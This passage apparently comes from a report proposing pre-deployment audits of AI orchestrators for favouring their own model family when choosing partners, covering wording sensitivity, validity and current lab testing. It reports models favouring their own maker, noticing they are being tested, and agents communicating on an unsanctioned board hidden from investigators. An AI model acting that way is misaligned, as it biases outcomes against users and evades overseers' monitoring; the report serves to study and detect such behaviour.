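| With labels hidden, does it favour its own family's proposals? | More than 3 points above the reference agent | 2 points (−2 to 6) | Cannot tell |
| With labels hidden, does more of family B still lack work? | Gap above 10 points | 4 points (2 to 6) | Acceptable |

The company should hide the labels from the orchestrator before deploying it, and can keep them in its own records for later audits, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend. It can report that, in the societies tested, any remaining preference the orchestrator has for its own family left a smaller share of family B without work than the company had defined as harmful. It can't claim that the orchestrator has no such preference, because the third question is still open.

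The company should also decide before the audit what it will do if the result is "cannot tell". Otherwise, it will be tempted to treat it as a pass. A limited release is reasonable here because the fourth result puts a limit on the damage. Without that result, the company would have good reason to wait.

### Sensitivity to wording

Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, showed how much wording could matter with older models. They had agents running on Llama 2 and Llama 3 discuss economic policy, and compared the changes in the agents' opinions with a standard mathematical model. One prompt asked which side a post supported. In Llama 2 simulations, rewording this question without changing its meaning raised the error rate from 12% to 44% in the most densely connected of four networks. In the other three, error rates rose from 9–16% to 18–26%. Removing line breaks and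 apostrophes from all the prompts reduced Llama 3's average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

The rewording affected only the step that turned text into a number, so the 44% partly reflects measurement error rather than a change in agents' behavior. A hiring audit avoids that step because the software records each choice directly. The wording of the profiles and instructions can still affect the choice.

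The way researchers prompt newer models also affects the results. With GPT-4.1 models, Kilaru and colleagues varied the prompt language and kept the personas the same. Ties within a religion rose to 1.74 times the chance level when the prompt was in Hindi and the model wrote out the whole network at once. Political ties stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 times chance across all languages and methods. Each condition had only two networks, so some of these differences may be noise. Kilaru and colleagues recommend testing at least two prompt formats and two languages.

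In the invented audit, chance alone would give the results for the 20 wordings a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The observed standard deviation was 4.5 points, which implies that the true preference varies across wordings with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. For most wordings, the orchestrator would therefore pick its own family between 51% and 61% of the time. Some wordings would fall below the company's 53% threshold, so the auditor should test the exact wording planned for deployment with many more pairs. Switching to a wording that passes is an unreliable fix, because a later edit to the prompt could bring the preference back.

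### Whether the results carry over to deployment

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed simulations that use language models to represent people. Many studies judged a simulation by whether it looked plausible, or by outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism in question. An audit is easier in one respect, because it tests the agents that the company will deploy, which don't have to resemble people, but it still has to test them under conditions similar to those in deployment.

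Test agents can match average behaviour without reproducing how much it varies. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half explicitly checked how much behaviour varied between agents. Most of those that did found less variation than among people. Deployed agents may vary more than test agents because they will have different instructions and histories. If so, an audit could overstate how often deployed agents all avoid the same candidate.

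**The surrounding software.** An agent's preferences can depend on the program that runs it. *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments in which Claude Opus 4.6 chose which AI model should act as a judge, for example in a contract dispute. Inside Anthropic's command-line coding tool, it appointed Claude 92% of the time, even when the prompt recommended a competitor. Without the tool, it did so only 7% of the time. The comparison doesn't show which part of the tool caused the difference, but an audit of the bare model would have missed the preference almost entirely. The auditor should test the complete system, including its hidden instructions and tools.

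**Choice sets.** A test that delivers all proposals together cannot measure the advantage of answering first. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, customers got much worse results as the market grew, so the findings of an audit with ten candidates may not apply to a search with hundreds. How the chooser receives information can also affect its choice. Gao and colleagues gave orchestrators access to the same performance profiles in two ways. The orchestrators picked the best-qualified model in 29.5% of delegations when they had to look the profiles up, but in only 20.8% when the prompt also included a description from the start.

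**New model versions.** Any update to the model can change its preferences. The swap test takes only 2,000 choices, compared with 80,000 for each set of societies, so the company can repeat it after every update. It should rerun the societies if the swap result changes noticeably, or if the update affects how agents use job counts or memory. A shorter swap test would be too likely to miss small preferences. With 200 pairs, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the own-family share were about 55% or higher.

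An agent may recognise that it is being tested. *The Quiet Bundling* gave Claude invented evidence in favour of OpenAI's software, and Claude wrote in its reasoning that the benchmarks "seem designed to push toward OpenAI". Two nearly identical partner profiles could look just as artificial. The auditor can make a test harder to recognise by replaying real jobs and changing only the family labels. The auditor can also compare runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but this is less reliable because an agent may notice a test without saying so.

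Agents can form ties that the log doesn't record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that some of their communication was missing from the investigators' data.

A pilot with real jobs is the best check on most of these problems. The company could show the labels on a random half of the lists in the first 4,000 jobs. If the swap test's result holds for real jobs, family A's share of hires should initially be about 6 percentage points higher on the lists with labels. The pilot would measure this difference to within about 3 points. Since the labels are known to cause harm, the pilot should be short and its job counts should not affect candidates later. The Gradient Institute advises testing multi-agent systems in stages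 that increase their exposure to possible harm, and combining simulations with observational data.

### Current practice

AI developers test for self-preference, but the published tests mostly concern ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which models rated transcripts, some labelled in the prompt as Claude's. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured those transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

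A low score on such a test is weak evidence of whom a model will choose. Opus 4.6 appointed Claude as judge 92% of the time inside the coding tool. *The Quiet Bundling* also had it grade code with randomly assigned authors and found no meaningful preference for code attributed to Claude. Yet when the model wrote programs that needed an AI service, it chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time.

Laboratories have also begun to test groups of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on coordination, conformity and collusion. In one, up to 80 agents built a game together, and the researchers measured how much code the agents shared and how many of their changes made it into the final version. Such data could show who chose to work with whom, but the published measures concern how well the group worked.

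Academic researchers have carried out the two halves of the audit separately. Del Giudice and colleagues swapped labels in small groups, and Fadaei and colleagues fitted a network model to a live platform. No laboratory or independent evaluator seems to have published a pre-deployment audit that uses a network model to study partner choice, so the combined procedure is still a proposal.
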